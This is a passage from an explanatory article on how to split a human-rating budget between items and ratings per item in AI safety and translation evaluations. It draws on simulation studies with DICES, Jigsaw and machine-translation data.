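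The oracle has the highest accuracy that any classifier could achieve, but not quite the highest possible ROC AUC, although Gordon and colleagues describe both scores as upper limits. ROC AUC depends on how a model ranks comments, and the oracle treats all comments with the same majority verdict alike. A model that ranked comments with many objectors above those with few could therefore achieve a higher ROC AUC.

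The size of the fall also depends on the estimate of f. The oracle's ROC AUC is 0.697 with no correction for inconsistency and 0.734 with the correction based on repeated labels. A substitute method, meant for datasets without repeated labels, infers each person's primary label from raters with similar habits and gives 0.806. All three are far below 1, so the main finding holds, but the exact figure is not reliable to two decimal places.

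To check the method, the researchers took 2,662 cases in which someone had rated the same comment at least three times, and treated that person's most common answer as the primary label. The correction removed 27% of the error that inconsistent raters caused in the oracle's measured accuracy, and 36% of the error in its ROC AUC.

The oracle's accuracy on other tasks varied with how much people disagreed. It was 63% for judging the credibility of articles, 80% for rating adult content, 91% for the CIFAR-10H photographs and 99.7% for choosing the meaning of an ambiguous word. For the last task, an ordinary test against majority labels is adequate.

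A low score against individuals doesn't always mean the model is at fault, since any single rule will draw objections from some users. The method also treats every disagreement as equally serious and gives no credit when a rater would have accepted either answer. It is most useful as an estimate of how many people a system will disappoint.

### One budget, two kinds of error

A developer who can afford 1,000 ratings could buy one rating for each of 1,000 replies, or 100 ratings for each of ten. Call the number of items N and the number of ratings per item K. If different people rate each item, the uncertainty in an average score has two parts:

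variance of the average = (variance between items) / N + (variance between ratings of one item) / (N × K)

The budget fixes N × K, so the second part stays the same however the developer divides the money. The first part shrinks as N grows. One rating per item is therefore always the most efficient way to estimate an average.

For the share of people who object to one particular reply, only K matters. The typical errors for 1,000 ratings of conversations like those in DICES, calculated from the same fitted distribution, are:

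| Items × ratings per item | Error in the overall "unsafe" rate | Error in one item's "unsafe" share |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 × 1 | 1.5 points | 45 points |
| 100 × 10 | 2.1 points | 14 points |
| 10 × 100 | 5.2 points | 4.5 points |

The first design is best for measuring how often a chatbot's replies upset people, but it can't be used to find out which replies people disagree about. This difference explains much of why studies seem to conflict on how many ratings an evaluation needs.

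### Simulated model comparisons

Few test sets have enough ratings to try out different designs, so researchers simulate them. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, used this procedure:

1. Fit a statistical model to a real dataset, describing how items differ and how people's ratings of one item vary.
2. Generate N items with K human ratings each.
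3. Generate K responses per item for model A from the same distribution, so that A imitates the raters perfectly.
4. Generate K responses per item for model B from a slightly disturbed distribution, so that B is worse by a known amount.
5. Measure how much closer A is to the human ratings than B.
6. Repeat this thousands of times, then do the same with the two models' responses mixed together, so that there is no real difference to find.

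If fewer than 5% of the mixed simulations give a difference as large as the real one, the researchers can use the design to distinguish the models. They then look for the smallest number of ratings that meets this threshold.

They tried this with seven datasets, including product reviews, abusive conversations with chatbots and posts about Brexit. One of their metrics was the average gap between the raters' mean score for an item and the model's. When model B was moderately worse than A, the smallest successful budget ranged from 2,000 ratings for toxic comments to 100,000 for the Brexit posts, while the real Brexit dataset has 6,720 ratings. In six of the seven datasets, the best result at the smallest budget came with 100 ratings per item.

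Those 100 ratings were hypothetical. Most of the datasets had only three to six ratings per item, too few to show how 100 would be distributed, so Homan and colleagues assumed a bell curve. The reliability of the results depends on that assumption, which may not hold when people are sharply divided, for example about a joke.

*Forest vs Tree* extended the method to labels such as "safe" and "unsafe", with up to 500 ratings per item. In each of its five datasets, at least one metric needed no more than 1,000 ratings in total. But the best number of ratings per item, K, depended heavily on the metric. For accuracy, which compares the majority label of the model's responses with the raters' majority label, the best K was 1 or 2 in four of the five datasets. For total variation, which adds up the differences between the model's and the raters' shares for each label, it was between 40 and 240.

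Accuracy works badly with many ratings because taking a majority vote hides the difference between models. Suppose that 70% of people label a reply "safe", that model A gives this label 70% of the time, and that noise lowers model B's rate to 64%. With 100 responses from each model, both majorities will almost always be "safe", so accuracy treats the models as equally good. Single responses do show the difference, because a random response from A matches a random person's label 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), compared with 55.6% for B.

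With a single rating there is no majority vote, so accuracy only measures how often the model agrees with a random person. The result for accuracy therefore doesn't show that one person's label is a sound ground truth.

### Ten conversations are not a safety test

*Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) presents this work as a roadmap for developers, who should check how many items the best designs contain before following it. In *Forest vs Tree*, the smallest successful budget for DICES with total variation as the metric was 500 ratings at 80 per conversation, which is enough for six conversations. With the same metric, the best design for one dataset of tweets had 250 ratings at 240 per item, which is enough for one tweet.

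One tweet is enough in the simulation because the noise affects model B's responses to every item. Real models usually differ on only some subjects. Suppose a new version of a chatbot gives dangerous advice in reply to one prompt in 200. A test with ten prompts would miss the problem 95% of the time, however many people judged each reply. A test with 1,000 prompts would include about five of the dangerous replies on average.

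The best number of ratings per item also depends on the statistical aim. For DICES, total variation separated the two models most clearly with 80 ratings per conversation, but the confidence interval around the difference was narrowest with seven. A developer may therefore need a different design to measure how much better one model is than to find out which is better.

### When the same people rate everything

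These simulations assume that new people rate each item. In most projects the same raters judge many items, so a panel that happens to be strict will be strict throughout. Suppose that raters' rates of saying "unsafe" typically differ from the average by 15 percentage points. With five raters, the overall rate will be off by about seven points (15/√5), and adding more items won't reduce this error. With 100 raters, the error falls to 1.5 points.

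Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, accounted for this by repeatedly sampling real ratings instead of using a fitted distribution. In one version, they drew new raters for every conversation. In the other, they drew one panel of raters and used its ratings for all the conversations, which is possible with DICES-350 because every rater judged every conversation.

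| DICES-350 | Smallest budget | Best K | Conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in label shares, new raters each time | 1,000 | 40 | 25 |
| Gap in label shares, same raters throughout | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
| Accuracy, new raters each time | 5,000 | 40 | 125 |
| Accuracy, same raters throughout | 5,000 | 40 | 125 |

Under the first metric, which is closely related to total variation, tracking raters raised the best K from 40 to 100. The true optimum could be higher, because 100 was the largest value the researchers tried. Nearby values might also do almost as well, since the researchers report which K gave the lowest p-value (the share of mixed simulations that match the real difference) but not how much higher the p-value was for those values.

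There is firmer evidence that evaluations need more ratings. When the two models were more alike, the minimum number of ratings for the gap in label shares rose from 1,000 to 2,500 once the simulation tracked which rater gave each rating. For accuracy, the minimum rose from 25,000 to more than 50,000, the most the researchers allowed. An evaluation that doesn't account for who gave each rating can therefore show a significant difference that a new panel would not reproduce.

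The accuracy results also show how much these recommendations depend on the simulation. For the same dataset and nominal amount of noise, *Forest vs Tree* gives a best design of 1,000 conversations with one rating each, while the 2026 paper gives 125 conversations with 40 ratings each. Developers should therefore not assume that either K applies to every evaluation.

### Single ratings of more translations

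*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024), a study of machine translation, seems to point the other way. Professional translators marked errors in the output of 15 English–German and 13 English–Chinese systems, counting one human translator in each group as a system. The systems had translated the same 181 documents, and three people rated each translation.

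The researchers simulated repeated studies by drawing different subsets of these ratings. They calculated how often a second study gave the same order for every pair of systems that had differed significantly in the first. With the total number of ratings fixed, rating n documents once each consistently gave more stable rankings than rating n/2 documents twice each.

The variance formula predicts this, because the rankings came from average scores. *Forest vs Tree* also found that accuracy usually needs only one or two ratings per item. The studies that favour 40 or 100 ratings mostly measured how closely a model reproduces the spread of people's judgements instead.

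The tasks also differ. Professional translators with detailed guidelines look for errors, and though some are harsher than others, they all try to apply the same standard, whereas raters who judge whether a joke is offensive may have no common standard. Riley and colleagues warn that their advice may not carry over to raters without the translators' expertise. They also compared only one rating with two, so their data can't show what would happen with 50.

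They also found that rankings were much more stable when the same person rated every system's translation of a document, which may matter more to most developers. In the English–German data, this roughly doubled the chance of a successful repetition compared with assigning translations to raters at random. A harsh rater then lowers every system's score, rather than only the scores of the systems they happened to judge. This adds no cost because it changes only which translations each person rates.

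### Dividing the budget

A developer comparing two chatbots' average safety should therefore buy one rating per reply, use as many prompts as possible, and have the same person judge both chatbots' replies to each prompt. Many people should supply the ratings, with a limit on how many each person gives. The usual three to five ratings per reply are a poor compromise for this purpose, because they use money that could pay for more prompts but still give only a rough idea of how divided people are about any one reply.

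Measuring disagreement takes dozens of ratings per item, and comparing four groups of 25 raters would take 100. Few developers can afford this for a whole test set, so it makes sense to collect that many ratings for only a sample of items.

With 5,000 ratings, for example, a developer could collect one rating for each of 3,000 replies and 50 ratings for each of 40 others. If 150 people each supplied 20 of the single ratings, the overall "unsafe" rate would be accurate to about 1.5 percentage points, assuming raters differ in strictness as much as before. If the 40 replies were chosen at random, they would show how often a large minority of raters disagrees with a modest majority. If the aim is to improve the policy, the developer should choose difficult cases instead.

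The evaluation should include a few hundred more ratings of repeated items to check how consistent the raters are. The final margin of error should come from resampling both the items and the raters, using each rater's identifier, because resampling only the items ignores how much the ratings could change with a new panel.

All these calculations assume that the raters are a representative sample of the people whose judgement matters. Homan and colleagues point out that a significance test accounts only for chance variation in sampling and can't detect an unrepresentative pool. If everyone in the pool is unusually tolerant of insults, a larger evaluation will estimate the pool's views more precisely without correcting that bias.

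Some evaluations need a verdict on each reply instead of an average, for instance to decide which replies to use as examples in a safety policy. Buying 50 ratings for a reply that nobody minds wastes money. Jigsaw collected four to ten ratings per comment, with the extra ratings going to comments whose first raters had disagreed. A developer could do the same with a higher limit, and record a reply as disputed if the vote is still close at that limit.
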